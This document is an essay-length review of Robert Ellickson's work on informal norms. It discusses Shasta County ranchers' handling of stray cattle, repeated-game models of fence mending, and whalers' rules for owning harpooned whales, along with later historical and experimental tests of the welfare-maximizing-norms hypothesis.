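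However, Ellickson found that residents of closed range were no quicker to demand payment than those of open range, which suggests that open-range law was not the main reason people absorbed losses. Bogue's first priority was also to find the owner in both kinds of range. Ellickson's account remains the better one for two ranchers with cattle on either side of a fence. The law established who owned the land and the animals, and the ranchers worked out the rest between themselves.

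Yngvesson's argument is more persuasive when a newcomer with five acres and a vegetable garden lives next to a rancher with 200 head of cattle. The newcomer had little to offer the rancher or withhold from him. To keep the next cow out, he could pay for a fence, threaten to shoot, or ask his county supervisor to close the range.

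## The hypothesis that close-knit groups develop welfare-maximizing norms

Ellickson thought that what he had seen between ranchers would hold wherever people depend on one another and hear about each other's conduct. In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (1989), he argued that people in a close-knit group tend to develop wealth-maximizing norms for ordinary problems. In his 1991 book, he made the broader claim that members of such a group "develop and maintain norms" that maximize the total welfare they get from "their workaday affairs with one another" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten).

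Nearly every term in that sentence limits the claim, starting with "norm". *Norms in Law and Economics*, a survey of the field, cites Ellickson's remark that the word can mean either what people normally do or what they should copy to avoid punishment. The hypothesis uses the word in the second sense. Traditionalists normally let their cattle wander in the forest, but most residents thought a rancher should keep his animals off a neighbor's grass.

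### Close-knit groups

In a close-knit group, informal power is spread broadly among members, and information about their conduct circulates easily. Residents of a remote island form such a group, while customers at a singles bar in Chicago's O'Hare Airport do not. Size alone does not determine whether a group is close-knit, although gossip usually works better in a small population. One person can belong to several close-knit groups, such as at work, at church and in the neighborhood.

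Members of a close-knit group need not like one another. Ellickson imagined three black and three white firefighters from a racially divided union, adrift in a well-stocked lifeboat. He predicted that they would cooperate, because each could now help or hurt the others and nobody could leave.

In a company town, one timber company might own the jobs, the houses and the store. Everyone knows everyone's business, so information circulates well enough, but the company can evict a family, and the family can do nothing comparable in return. If the company saves $500 a year by dumping sawdust in the creek and the residents lose $3,000, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a norm against dumping. The hypothesis could still apply to how the mill hands lend each other tools or swap shifts, if power among them is roughly equal.

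Two ranchers who share a fence fit the definition of a close-knit group well, but it is less clear that a rancher and a ranchette owner do. If Yngvesson is right that ranchette owners had little power over the ranchers next door, ranchers and ranchette owners did not form one close-knit group, and how they treated each other is poor evidence for or against Ellickson's hypothesis.

### Workaday affairs

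Suppose two families in a close-knit group have fought for twenty years over who owns a meadow, at a cost far above what the meadow is worth. Their feud doesn't count against the hypothesis, because Ellickson limited his claim to dealings among people who already share ground rules for holding and trading property, which in turn require rules against murder, theft and enslavement. He needed the ground rules to measure welfare. An observer has to estimate what things are worth from voluntary exchanges, and nobody can sell or rent a meadow while its ownership is in dispute.

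Excluding ground rules from the hypothesis is reasonable, but it removes much of the disagreement with Hobbes. He thought people could not keep ground rules without a sovereign, and even perfect evidence for the hypothesis would not settle whether he was right. Ground rules are also hard to distinguish from the norms the hypothesis covers. Ellickson applied it to whalers' norms about who owned a harpooned whale, which looks very much like a dispute over title.

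He also excluded norms that only move wealth from one person to another, such as norms of charity. He relied on the law and economics scholar Mitch Polinsky, who had argued that taxes and welfare programs usually redistribute wealth more cheaply than other legal rules do. Ellickson assumed that people who make norms accept this argument. Astral Codex Ten calls this a stretch but finds the resulting prediction consistent with Shasta County, where a poor man must still watch his cattle and a rich man doesn't owe extra fencing because of his wealth.

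### Welfare, and whose welfare counts

Welfare includes leisure, health, status, friendship and parenthood as well as money. Ellickson valued each of these at what it is worth to an ordinary member of the group, because neighbors cannot read each other's minds. One rancher felt a special duty to maintain the fence he shared with an alfalfa grower. This fits the definition because anyone would lose more from trampled alfalfa than from eaten grass, whereas a neighbor's sentimental attachment to one patch of grass would not earn him the same consideration.

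Arguments for this hypothesis can easily become circular. For example, one might infer from ranchers' tolerance of strays that strays do them little harm, and then conclude that tolerating strays maximizes their welfare. Astral Codex Ten's anonymous reviewer admits to having reasoned this way while writing the essay. One way to avoid the circularity is to look at choices that no norm governs. If ranchers are free to build more fence and don't, the trespasses that the extra fence would prevent probably cost them less than the fence would.

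The hypothesis concerns only the total welfare of a group's members. The cattlemen's custom of not paying cash for trespass may have been good for cattlemen as a group, partly because it left farmers to bear their own losses. The custom counts as welfare-maximizing if the group consists of cattlemen, but perhaps not if it includes the farmers. Ellickson acknowledged this limit and pointed out that whalers' norms may have harmed outsiders more than they benefited the whalers.

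A norm can maximize welfare and still be unfair to some members. A norm that gives Jones $100 and Smith nothing produces more total welfare than one that gives each of them $45. Ellickson meant the hypothesis to describe what close-knit groups do, not to recommend norms over other forms of control. He did not claim that loosely connected people would do equally well.

Astral Codex Ten adds that "develop and maintain" must describe a direction of change, since norms can't adjust as soon as conditions change. That is sensible, but it lets a defender of the hypothesis easily excuse any wasteful norm by saying the group hasn't finished adapting. The reviewer's biggest complaint about the book is that Ellickson never says how fast norms are supposed to improve.

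Even with these limits, the hypothesis conflicts with some well-known positions. The social theorist Jon Elster regards many norms as dysfunctional. Marxists expect norms to serve a small part of the group, and many anthropologists think norms are mainly symbolic and have little to do with costs and benefits.

### Why a neighbor mends the fence

Ellickson used game theory to explain how cooperation could last without a court to enforce it. philh (2020), in *Specialized Labor and Counterfactual Compensation*, works through the two games in Ellickson's book. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

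Reed and Soto, the invented ranchers, share a fence. Each spring, either man can spend $60 in time and wire working on it. Each man's work saves them $40 apiece in lost grass and time spent chasing cattle.

| | Soto mends | Soto skips |
|---|---|---|
| Reed mends | Each gains $20 | Reed loses $20, Soto gains $40 |
| Reed skips | Reed gains $40, Soto loses $20 | Neither gains anything |

Reed is $20 better off skipping whether or not Soto mends. He gets $40 instead of $20 if Soto mends, and nothing instead of a $20 loss if Soto skips. The same is true for Soto. In a single year, two men who think only of themselves therefore leave the fence alone, and each gets nothing instead of the $20 he would have gotten if both had mended.

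The calculation changes when they expect to face the same choice every spring. Game theorists use standard letters for the payoffs:

- T, for temptation, is what a man gets by skipping while the other mends ($40).
- R, for reward, is what each gets when both mend ($20).
- P, for punishment, is what each gets when neither mends ($0).

Let w be the weight that Reed puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's, somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose also that if Reed skips once, Soto will never mend again. If Reed always mends, his total is R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−w). If he skips, he gets T this year and P in every later year, which adds up to T + wP/(1−w). Mending pays at least as well when

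R/(1−w) ≥ T + wP/(1−w).

Multiplying both sides by (1−w) gives R ≥ (1−w)T + wP. Rearranging this gives the condition for cooperation:

w ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The numerator is what Reed gains by skipping the mending once. The denominator is the difference between his best possible year and a year after he has skipped. Here the fraction is 20/40, so Reed mends if next year matters at least half as much to him as this year.

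Soto does not need to be so unforgiving. Suppose he skips one year after Reed skips one, then goes back to mending if Reed does. Reed would gain $20 in the first year and lose $40 in the second, when he mends alone. With these figures, the threshold is again one half.

### When one neighbor is about to leave

The value of w depends on how much Reed prefers money now to money later and how likely he is to have the same neighbor next year. If he values a dollar next year at 95 cents, w is 0.95 times the probability that both men will still be there a year later.

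| Chance that both stay another year | Weight on next year (w) | Value of always mending | Value of skipping now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | $400 | $40 |
| 90% | 0.86 | $138 | $40 |
| 50% | 0.48 | $38 | $40 |
| 20% | 0.19 | $25 | $40 |
| 0% | 0 | $20 | $40 |

Reed still has a strong reason to mend the fence if his chance of moving each year is one in ten. If the chance is one in two, he is slightly better off skipping the repair. If he has already sold the ranch, nothing Soto does next spring can affect him, so he has no selfish reason to mend it.

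A departure date that both men know can also end cooperation in the years before it. If Reed will leave after five years, Soto can expect him to skip mending the fence in the fifth, so Soto has no reason to mend it that year either. Since both will skip the fifth year anyway, neither risks losing the other's future help by skipping the fourth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. Real neighbors probably don't reason that far, and many would mend the fence out of habit or conscience. But people who expect to leave sometimes behave worse. Ellickson suggested this as one possible reason American whalers began suing each other when their industry declined. Ellis had three miles of roadside fence torn down before he moved away.

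### What gossip adds

Reed and Soto deal with each other about more than a fence. Suppose Soto's help with water and brush burning is worth another $60 a year to Reed, and Soto would stop helping the year after Reed skipped. P stays at zero, but T and R both rise by $60 because Reed still gets the help in the year he skips. If three other neighbors each do Reed favors worth $60 a year and would also stop once they heard he had skipped, T and R both rise by another $180.

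| What Reed would lose from next year | T | R | P | Lowest w at which mending pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soto's work on the fence | $40 | $20 | $0 | 0.50 |
| All of Soto's help | $100 | $80 | $0 | 0.20 |
| All of Soto's help, and that of three neighbors | $280 | $260 | $0 | 0.07 |

If Reed has only a 20 percent chance of staying each year, he gives the next year a weight of 0.19. Soto alone can't quite give him a reason to mend, even by withdrawing all his help, but Soto and three neighbors can. A multiplex relationship and plenty of gossip can therefore give a man a reason to mend, as a longer future would. But they give him none if he is certain to leave, unless his reputation will follow him.

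The last row depends on the other neighbors acting on what they hear. Passing on gossip takes very little effort, but anyone who refuses to help Reed risks losing the help of a man who may have been a useful neighbor to everyone but Soto. A selfish neighbor would therefore rather let others punish him.

Someone could reward those who punish and think less of those who don't, but that person also needs a reason to do so. Ellickson illustrated the problem with a young man who tackled a pickpocket to recover a woman's wallet. She rewarded him by thanking him in a letter to *The New York Times*, but something had to motivate her to write the letter and an editor to print it.

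In Astral Codex Ten's reconstruction, Ellickson's answer is that a few people who enforce norms at every level may be enough. They correct both the careless rancher and the neighbors who tolerate the carelessness, and those neighbors then correct others. Respected elders could fill this role, as could a god whom people believed to be watching. In Shasta County, the threat of a closure also gave cattlemen a selfish reason to discipline a careless rancher.

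### The Even-Up strategy

The best-known strategy for a repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. It treats small and large matters alike, so a neighbor who followed it strictly might refuse to help in a flood because the other neighbor had not mended a fence.

Ellickson proposed a strategy called Even-Up, which resembles the mental accounts that ranchers kept. He described a tournament to test it, in which the stakes vary and perhaps one round in five has payoffs twenty times the usual size. Players may also pay each other between rounds. An Even-Up player keeps a running balance with each partner:

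- When the balance is near zero, he does whatever is best for the two of them together.
- When he is in debt, he makes a payment.
- When his partner is in debt, he skips work that he would otherwise do, but only if the debt is more than half of what he would owe for skipping. Otherwise skipping would leave the account further out of balance.

A man who skips the work owes the one who did it the difference between what the worker would have had if both had worked and what he actually got. If Reed mends alone, he loses $20 instead of gaining $20, so Soto owes him $40. Paying that debt leaves Soto with nothing, when he would have had $20 by mending.

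Suppose that Soto skips the fence repair one spring and doesn't pay, leaving him $40 in debt to Reed. Then a flood tears out the fence, and the stakes of the repair are twenty times higher than usual. Reed would run up an $800 debt if he skipped the flood repair to collect the $40, so he does his share of the work. He stays home from the next ordinary repair while Soto mends the fence, which settles the debt. A tit-for-tat player would have skipped the flood repair, and the two ranches together would have lost $400 over a $40 debt.

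Keeping accounts near zero also limits how much a neighbor can still owe when he leaves. An Even-Up player in Larry Brennan's place would have accepted the hay that Ellis offered.

Ellickson's other game, Specialized Labor, covers jobs that one person does better alone. Suppose Reed owns a post driver, and a repair is worth $40 to each man. The repair would cost Reed $50 if he did it alone, Soto $80 if he did it alone, or each man $30 if they worked together. It is cheapest for Reed to do it all, but he then loses $10, whereas he would have gained $10 if both had worked. Soto therefore owes him $20. After that payment, Reed is $10 ahead and Soto is $20 ahead, and neither could do better by changing what he did.

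It seems odd that the man who stayed home ends up better off. philh criticizes Ellickson for not mentioning this but doesn't think it matters much, because a skilled worker also saves himself money on other jobs. Ellickson expected norms to reward people for unusual skill and to punish them only for falling below the ordinary level.

A more serious objection is that both games assume nobody would do the work for his own benefit alone, which is often untrue of fences. If a repair costs $60 and saves each man $70, Reed will mend the fence alone rather than leave it broken. He would like Soto to share the work, but Soto has little reason to believe a threat to leave the fence broken, since carrying it out would cost Reed $10. Reed needs some other way to get even, such as being slow with the water. This case may be closer to ordinary upkeep in Shasta County, where ranchers mended fences on their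 own initiative.

Ellickson predicted that Even-Up would do well in his tournament. He accepted that the hypothesis would lose credibility if other strategies could exploit a society of Even-Up players, or if Even-Up could not become established among players using other strategies. philh shares the prediction but doesn't trust his own intuition or Ellickson's. He worries that partners with different ideas of fairness might take turns retaliating because only one of them is satisfied at a time. That seems a real danger for Reed and Soto, who may disagree about what two days of fence work are worth.

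### Adding up the cost of a norm

The repeated game explains why neighbors might stick to a norm that benefits them both, but it doesn't show that they will arrive at the best one. Caplan considered this the only weakness of the book. Comparing one norm with another requires a separate calculation.

In 1989 Ellickson defined the best norm as the one that minimizes two things together: transaction costs, and the losses that members suffer when they miss a chance to make themselves better off. For straying cattle, this comes to

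trespass losses + prevention + the cost of settling disputes.

Compensation doesn't appear in the sum, because a dollar one member pays another leaves the total unchanged. For the same reason, eaten grass is a loss to the group only to the extent that it was worth more to the landowner than the feed it saved the cow's owner.

The figures below are invented for a valley with five ranchers and twenty neighbors whose land cattle could damage. Each trespass does $10 of damage, net of the feed the cow's owner saves. Each rancher would have to spend an extra $300 a year on fence work to keep cattle in, while each neighbor would have to spend $100 a year to keep them out. The $100 is roughly the yearly cost of fencing a twenty-acre ranchette, with $1,400 of materials spread over twenty years and $30 a year for upkeep.

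| Norm | Trespass losses | Prevention | Settling disputes | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner always pays cash | 40 × $10 = $400 | 5 × $300 = $1,500 | 40 × $25 = $1,000 | $2,900 |
| Victim fences cattle out | 30 × $10 = $300 | 20 × $100 = $2,000 | $0 | $2,300 |
| Owner responsible, small losses lumped | 45 × $10 = $450 | 5 × $300 = $1,500 | 45 × $2 = $90 | $2,040 |

Under the first norm, two people have to inspect the damage and agree on a price after every trespass, which takes $25 worth of their time to settle a $10 loss. The third norm replaces this with a telephone call and a mental note. Ranchers may be slightly less careful when they don't have to pay each time, so the table includes five more trespasses, but these add only $50 to the losses.

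Ellickson also compared the Shasta County norm with a rule that would hold a cattle owner responsible only if he had been careless. Under such a rule, neighbors would have to investigate each escape. They avoid this with strict responsibility, but they must hold the owner responsible more often. Since they do so by adjusting a mental account, the extra cases take almost no effort.

The choice between fencing in and fencing out depends on who can prevent trespass more cheaply. Ellickson thought ranchers could, because they knew more about barbed wire and could each act alone, while the victims would have to coordinate. Astral Codex Ten objects that a landowner can fence his own land without coordinating with anyone, and that motorists, who would have to coordinate, are not members of the group. It suggests a simpler reason for the same conclusion, which is that there were probably fewer ranchers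 than potential victims.

The table relies on that reason, and changing the number of victims can reverse the result. With only four vulnerable neighbors, and trespasses reduced in proportion, fencing out costs $460 a year and the Shasta County norm costs $1,608. With these figures, owner responsibility becomes cheaper only when there are at least 18 neighbors. Ellickson similarly predicted that the norm in the mid-nineteenth century would have left an isolated farmer to fence his own field. California's 1850 law did leave the fencing to the farmer, but Ellickson's own fieldwork showed that a statute is not evidence of a norm. Testing his prediction would require evidence of how neighbors treated each other at the time.

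The same calculation raises a problem at Round Mountain in 1973. Enclosing Paul Totten's thirty square miles of leased forest, if it had been a square, would have taken 22 miles of fence, or about $44,000 in materials at 1982 prices. A square alfalfa field the size of John Woodbury's would have needed about a mile and a quarter, or $2,450. It was almost certainly cheaper for Woodbury to fence his crop than for Totten to fence the forest. Bob Moquet's belief in fencing out, which Ellickson treated as deviant, may therefore have been the welfare-maximizing norm there, at least until enough ranchettes appeared below the forest.

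Ellickson could answer that traditionalists dealt too rarely with the people their cattle affected to belong to the same close-knit group. That would make the case consistent with the hypothesis, but the Round Mountain disputes could then no longer count as evidence for it.

### Who controls conduct, and by what rules

Informal norms are one of several means of control. Ellickson's article *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*, based on a 2016 lecture, restates his book's scheme, which sorts control by who exercises it.

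| Who exercises control | Example from Shasta County |
|---|---|
| The person himself | Kevin O'Hara pays for his neighbor's corn because he feels responsible |
| The other party | A landowner threatens to kill a bull if it comes back |
| Diffuse social forces | Neighbors gossip about a rancher who is slow to collect a stray |
| Private organizations | Cattlemen's Association directors hear complaints about Ellis |
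| Government | The Board of Supervisors closes the range |

Ellickson admits that the book gave organizations little attention because they were not central to life in rural Shasta County.

He also sorted norms by what they settle.

| Kind of norm | What it settles | Example from Shasta County |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | Which conduct deserves reward or punishment | Owners are responsible for their animals |
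| Remedial | What the reward or punishment should be | Repay a neighbor in kind, and warn him before harming his animals |
| Procedural | How people learn what happened and pass it on | Gossip about an offender should be true |
| Constitutive | How the group organizes itself and holds together | Neighbors serve in the volunteer fire department |
| Controller-selecting | Who should deal with a dispute | Keep trespass out of court, but feel free to sue a trucker |

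Ellickson applied the cost test to remedial norms as well. Under these norms, a victim was supposed to start with the least destructive steps, such as giving notice, then gossip, and only then seize or destroy property. Destroying a cow leaves the group poorer than keeping it would, but a victim who keeps it may look like a thief, and the owner may strike back. Destruction is more clearly a punishment, and the victim can adjust its severity more finely, since he can wound a cow but can't seize part of one.

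Controller-selecting norms explain why Moquet and his brother could sue motorists without much disapproval while Doug Heinz could not sue a neighbor. Ellickson found the same division in the legal scholar David Fagundes's study of roller derby skaters. A skater who thought another had copied her stage name complained to the volunteers who kept a private register of names, but she was free to go to court if a filmmaker used it.

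Courts sometimes leave disputes to the people involved. In *Kilgrow v. Kilgrow* (1958), a married couple disagreed about whether their seven-year-old should attend a religious or a public school, and the Alabama Supreme Court held that the courts had no jurisdiction to decide the matter.

Organizations can also take over the job of punishing misconduct. When the Uruguayan soccer player Luis Suárez bit an opponent at the 2014 World Cup, Brazil didn't prosecute him, the opponent didn't sue, and no player is known to have retaliated. FIFA, soccer's world governing body, banned him for four months and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs. Ellickson argues that a private association tends to step in when it can handle the problem more efficiently than anyone else.

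## Does the evidence show that such norms maximize welfare?

Ellickson recorded which norms people in Shasta County followed, but he did not measure the norms' costs or compare the norms with alternatives. He did not count the trespasses in a year, time the telephone calls, or work out what the same neighbors would have spent if every farmer had fenced his own crop. He published the hypothesis that such norms maximize welfare in 1989, seven years after most of the interviews. The interviews may have suggested the hypothesis, so they can't serve as an independent test of it.

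It would have counted against the hypothesis that these norms maximize welfare if ranchers who shared a fence and expected to stay for decades had billed each other for every day's grazing. The haggling would have been more trouble than the grass was worth, so the norm would have been plainly wasteful. Ellickson found that ranchers let such losses go. This is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because other theories predict the same thing. For example, ranchers would also let small losses go if they believed that good neighbors don't bill each other.

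A harder test would check whether the norm changes when the costs do. If norms maximize welfare, people should expect the cattle owner to build the fence in a valley with many gardens and few herds, and the farmer to build it where one field lies below miles of open forest. A researcher would have to work out which arrangement was cheaper from fence prices and land use before asking residents who should pay. At Round Mountain, the alfalfa was cheaper to fence than the forest, so it would count against the hypothesis if most people there blamed the traditionalists, but Ellickson did not report how many residents took each side.

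### Three rules for owning a whale

Ellickson's most detailed evidence from outside the county concerns British and American whalers between about 1750 and 1870. A single whale from the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, could be worth more than $2,000, about three times what an average American family earned in a year. A whale wounded by one crew might escape and be killed by another, or a carcass might break loose in a storm and drift to another ship. The captains, thousands of miles from a court, then had to decide who owned the whale.

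Ellickson argued that whalers were a close-knit group, despite how scattered they seem. In 1857 half of the whaling ships in the United States berthed at New Bedford, Massachusetts, where people could gossip about a captain's conduct at sea. Ships stayed out for three years or more, and when two of them met, their officers often spent hours together exchanging news, letters and supplies. Nantucket, the island that had earlier been the center of American whaling, also supplied captains to its rivals, and by 1812, 149 Nantucketers had commanded British whaling ships.

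If each ship's share of a whale matched its share of the work, every crew would have a reason to do its part. But captains would argue endlessly about who had contributed what. Ellickson therefore expected whalers to choose rules that rewarded the hardest part of the hunt and left little to argue about. He found three, each suited to how crews hunted a particular kind of whale:

| Rule | Whale and hunt | Who owned the whale |
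|---|---|---|
| Fast-fish, loose-fish | Right whales off Greenland, which were slow and mild enough for a crew to keep on a line | The ship attached to it. If it came loose, anyone could take it. |
| Iron holds the whale | Mainly sperm whales, which were fast, fought hard and swam in schools | The ship whose harpoon first stuck, as long as it kept up the chase and claimed the whale before another crew began cutting it up |
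| Split ownership | Sperm whales near the Galápagos Islands, and finback whales off Cape Cod | Near the Galápagos, the first harpooner and the final taker got half each. On Cape Cod, the killer kept the whale and paid the finder a small reward. |

The fast-fish rule was easy to apply because it was usually clear whether a line had held. It also dealt sensibly with lost carcasses by letting whoever found one keep it. Right whales often sank when they died, which forced the crew to cut the line, and came back up days later, when the ship that had killed them might be far away.

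That rule would have wasted many chances with sperm whales. Suppose a crew meets a school that will scatter in an hour. If it takes twenty minutes to secure each whale to the ship, the crew can claim three. If it takes five minutes to plant a harpoon tied to a float, which tires the whale and marks its position, the crew can harpoon twelve. Even if half escape, the crew ends up with six whales, twice as many, provided that other ships respect its claim to the whales it has harpooned.

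The Galápagos rule allowed ships to divide this work. The first to arrive could put floats on as many whales as possible and leave later ships to kill them. Off Cape Cod, whalers shot finbacks from a distance with explosive lances because the animals were too fast to chase. The dead whale sank and usually washed up some days later, where someone unconnected with whaling might find it. In *Ghen v. Rich* (1881), a federal judge upheld the local custom, reasoning that nobody would hunt finbacks if anyone who found a carcass could keep it.

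Ellickson admitted that nobody could have predicted these exact rules in advance, but he thought one could confidently predict which rules whalers would not adopt. They did not let a ship pull away a whale that another crew had already harpooned by attaching a stronger line, because everyone would then wait for others to start the hunt. They did not give the whole whale to whoever killed it, which would have left little reason to inflict the first wounds or to recover a lost carcass. They also did not give it to the ship with a "reasonable prospect" of a catch, which would have led to arguments.

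Ellickson also listed a rule favoring the first boat in the water, which would have encouraged crews to launch too early. The historian John Bockstoce had reported a counterexample, in which whalers in the western Arctic agreed to defer to the first boat lowered, though they tended to ignore the agreement when whales were scarce. Ellickson considered the evidence weak because it seemed to rest on an old man's memory of a voyage he had made at fifteen.

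The whaling study is a better test than Shasta County because Ellickson listed the rules whalers rejected and explained the losses each would have caused. But most of those rules were so bad that rejecting them shows only that whalers weren't foolish. To show that whalers maximized their welfare, he would have needed to compare their rules with the best available alternatives.

### Explaining the rules afterward

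Ellickson conceded that any after-the-fact explanation "risks being too pat". He already knew the whalers' rules when he looked for their advantages, and a clever economist can find some advantage in almost any rule.

Ellickson also pointed out a poor fit in his own account. If the rules suited the animals, a ship should have applied one rule to right whales and another to sperm whales wherever it met them, but the rule depended on the fishery. He suggested that, with dozens of species, it may have been simplest for each fishery to use the rule that suited its most valuable one. Crews also had to keep their boats and harpoons ready, which may have limited how much they could vary their methods.

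This reply is reasonable, but the uniform rule had drawbacks. In *Aberdeen Arctic Co. v. Sutter* (1862), one party's Inuit employees had put a float on a whale in the Greenland fishery, and another party's ship took it. The court ruled for the second party because the first could not prove an exception to the fast-fish rule in that fishery. A crew that used the American method off Greenland therefore risked losing its whale, even though Ellickson thought the iron rule suited that method better.

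The Sea of Okhotsk raises the opposite problem. Most of the whales there were bowheads, a passive species for which fast-fish might have been the better rule. All five reported American cases over who owned a whale at sea came from those waters. Ellickson suggested that American crews used to sperm whales may have had trouble switching back to fast-fish, but he thought the industry's decline was a simpler explanation for the lawsuits. If the crews did fail to switch, they were using a rule that no longer suited their prey, a mistake that a close-knit group should tend to correct under the hypothesis.

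### Why the whalers did nothing to save the whales

None of the three rules limited how many whales a ship could take or protected young or female whales. The rules made overhunting worse by helping crews work together. Whalers emptied one fishery after another and had to sail to ever more remote seas.

Ellickson replied that an accurate quota would have required a scientific understanding of how whales breed and a way to monitor catches around the world. He also argued that a trade association or a government could do this better than informal norms could, so whalers could sensibly leave the problem out of their norms.

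He also suggested that depleting whale stocks quickly might have been profitable for New England's whalers. They had reason to fear that ships from the American South, Japan or elsewhere would enter the business. Those ships would have been outside their control and might have taken any whales the New Englanders spared. Hunting without limits could therefore have been best for New England while being terrible for everyone else.

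The point about monitoring is persuasive. When two crews quarrel over a carcass, both know what happened, and the losing crew has good reason to tell other captains. When a crew kills a whale calf with no other ship in sight, every whaler loses a little, and nobody is there to complain. But this also means that a close-knit group can have good norms for sharing a catch while it destroys its own livelihood.

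The second reply is more speculative, because Ellickson gave no evidence that New Englanders reasoned this way. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can explain the killing of young whales as an effort to beat rivals to the catch, but could also have explained sparing them as foresight. Choosing between these explanations would require an estimate of what the New England fleet would have earned from a slower hunt.

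### Did whalers follow the rules?

Ellickson took much of his evidence on whaling from court reports. In *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, the historian Deal compared the official version of the British rule with the logbook of William Scoresby, a captain who hunted off Greenland in 1812.

Scoresby later defended the fast-fish rule in an account of the fishery, on much the same grounds as Ellickson. If a ship could keep its claim to a whale that had broken free, he wrote, captains would quarrel over how closely it had to follow. Other crews would hesitate to chase a loose whale, and some whales would get away. This is useful support for Ellickson because it comes from a working captain who explained the rule by the quarrels and lost whales it prevented.

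But Scoresby also thought it was robbery to take a whale that still carried another ship's harpoon, unless the first ship had little or no chance of recovering it. He would have preferred something closer to the American rule, and he blamed the other captains' self-interest for preventing it.

Scoresby's own crew put him in this position in July 1812. He had sent his boats to help another ship, the *John*, capture a whale that it had harpooned. The harpoon came out, and Scoresby's men caught the whale and insisted that it was theirs, as the fast-fish rule provided. Scoresby felt that "by the laws of honour" it belonged to the *John*, whose captain was his father. His men answered that the *John* had fallen too far behind to catch it. As Deal notes, they were supporting a claim under the fast-fish rule with an argument from the other rule.

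Deal (2011), in *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms*, went further, arguing that whalers in the Sea of Okhotsk had no universal rule and settled disputes case by case, using common sense. In his view, the court in *Swift v. Gifford* (1872) misunderstood their practices, and legal scholars then treated its opinion as proof that the fleet had a single standard. Both sides in that case had agreed in writing that the iron rule had long prevailed throughout the New England fishery, but Ellickson also thought it highly doubtful that the rule had been so universal.

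If Deal is right, Ellickson can still argue that people can settle valuable property disputes without a sovereign. The whalers Deal describes also belonged to a close-knit community under economic pressure to reach agreement. Deal's account would do more to weaken the argument about welfare, because no one can show that whalers chose the welfare-maximizing rule for bowheads if they had no settled rule. Deal also argues that British lawyers and judges helped to create whaling law and didn't merely approve what captains had worked out at sea.

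### The whaling rules in a laboratory

Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012) derived a prediction from Ellickson's explanation in *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*. To test it, they had 144 American undergraduates play a computer game in 24 groups of six. Each student steered a stick figure around a screen and threw lines at moving circles, which represented whales, though the instructions did not mention whales.

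In the first version of the game, a circle was worth $1. If two students caught the same one, each received 25 cents, so fighting over a circle wasted half its value. A plain line cost 10 cents. A colored line cost 20 cents and worked no better, but it marked the circle with the thrower's color. Paying for the mark made sense only if other players might respect it, so the use of colored lines suggested the iron rule and the use of plain ones suggested fast-fish.

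Half of the first twelve groups chased slow circles that were easy to catch, like right whales. The others chased fast circles that usually got away from the first line but were easier to catch afterward. The settings determine what a single throw of a plain line earns on average when nobody else interferes:

| | Slow circles | Fast circles |
|---|---|---|
| First throw at a circle | 75% chance of success, earning 65 cents | 25% chance of success, earning 15 cents |
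| Later throw at a circle that is still moving | 90% chance of success, earning 80 cents | 75% chance of success, earning 65 cents |
| Advantage of letting someone else go first | 15 cents | 50 cents |

When the circles are fast, a student gains much more by waiting for someone else to throw first. The iron rule should help there, because it rewards the first thrower even if the circle gets away. The experimenters therefore expected more colored lines in the groups with fast circles.

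All six of those groups followed fast-fish more often than the iron rule. Only three of the twelve groups, all with slow circles, largely stopped fighting over circles. They averaged 1.8 wasteful throws a round, compared with 8.0 in the other groups with slow circles. In each of the three, someone proposed a version of fast-fish in the chat room between rounds, such as "first tag first serve!" One of these groups also agreed to steal only from a player who kept breaking the agreement, and that player eventually reformed.

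Wilson and colleagues suspected that temperament mattered, since real whalers who could not respect a rule might have left the trade. In a second version, twelve students at a time played in pairs. The researchers then put the three pairs that had interfered least with each other into a "civil" group and the rest into a "rude" one, without telling the students. Over six later rounds with slow circles, the civil groups averaged 9.3 wasteful throws and the rude groups 29.3. With only six groups of each kind, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Five of the six civil groups followed fast-fish in more than 80 percent of their other throws.

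The experimenters then switched to fast circles without saying so. Across the civil groups, wasteful throws began to rise, which suggests that fast-fish was no longer working as well. But these groups did not use the iron rule more. Wilson and colleagues thought these groups might have been on the way to adopting it, since its use fell in the rude groups. That reading is generous, because nothing had replaced fast-fish when the game ended 13 rounds later, after about half an hour.

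It is also doubtful that the iron rule was the best one for this game. After the first few rounds, players caught nearly all the circles, fast or slow. Marking a circle cost an extra 10 cents and could not bring in many more, so a group that shared the circles peacefully under fast-fish may already have been earning as much as it could. If so, the students' behavior contradicted the experimenters' prediction but not Ellickson's hypothesis. The experiment better supports the more modest claim that people already inclined to cooperate can agree on a cheap rule and mostly keep to it.

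### Cattle and fences in older settlements

Ellickson also looked for evidence of how people had treated straying animals in the nineteenth century, but reported that the search was "unavailing". He suggested that historians try old diaries, letters and newspapers. The historian Peter Karsten, who wrote *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, had already been collecting such material for another study. It came from North America, Australia and New Zealand, and dated from the seventeenth to the early twentieth century.

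In long-settled places, many of the farmers he studied behaved much like the ranchers of Shasta County. In the 1830s, John Galbraith of Ontario complained in his diary about a neighbor's calves in his orchard, but seems to have taken it no further. In New Zealand, the sheep farmer Charles Tripp wrote sharply to a neighbor on December 19, 1867, asking him to share a boundary fence, and the neighbor had agreed by Christmas Day. Some years later, another neighbor's rabbit hunter killed one of Tripp's mules and burned down a hut. Tripp offered the hunter the use of his other huts and mules, and asked only that the neighbor share the cost if it happened again.

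Elsewhere, similar disputes became dangerous. In Salem Village, Massachusetts, Rebecca Nurse found the Holton family's pigs in her field around 1689 and called for her son to get a gun. Sarah Holton replied that the pigs were properly yoked and that the Nurses' fence was down. Holton's husband later went blind and died, and she accused Nurse of witchcraft. In Ontario in 1842, a farmer shot a man dead during a quarrel over cattle.

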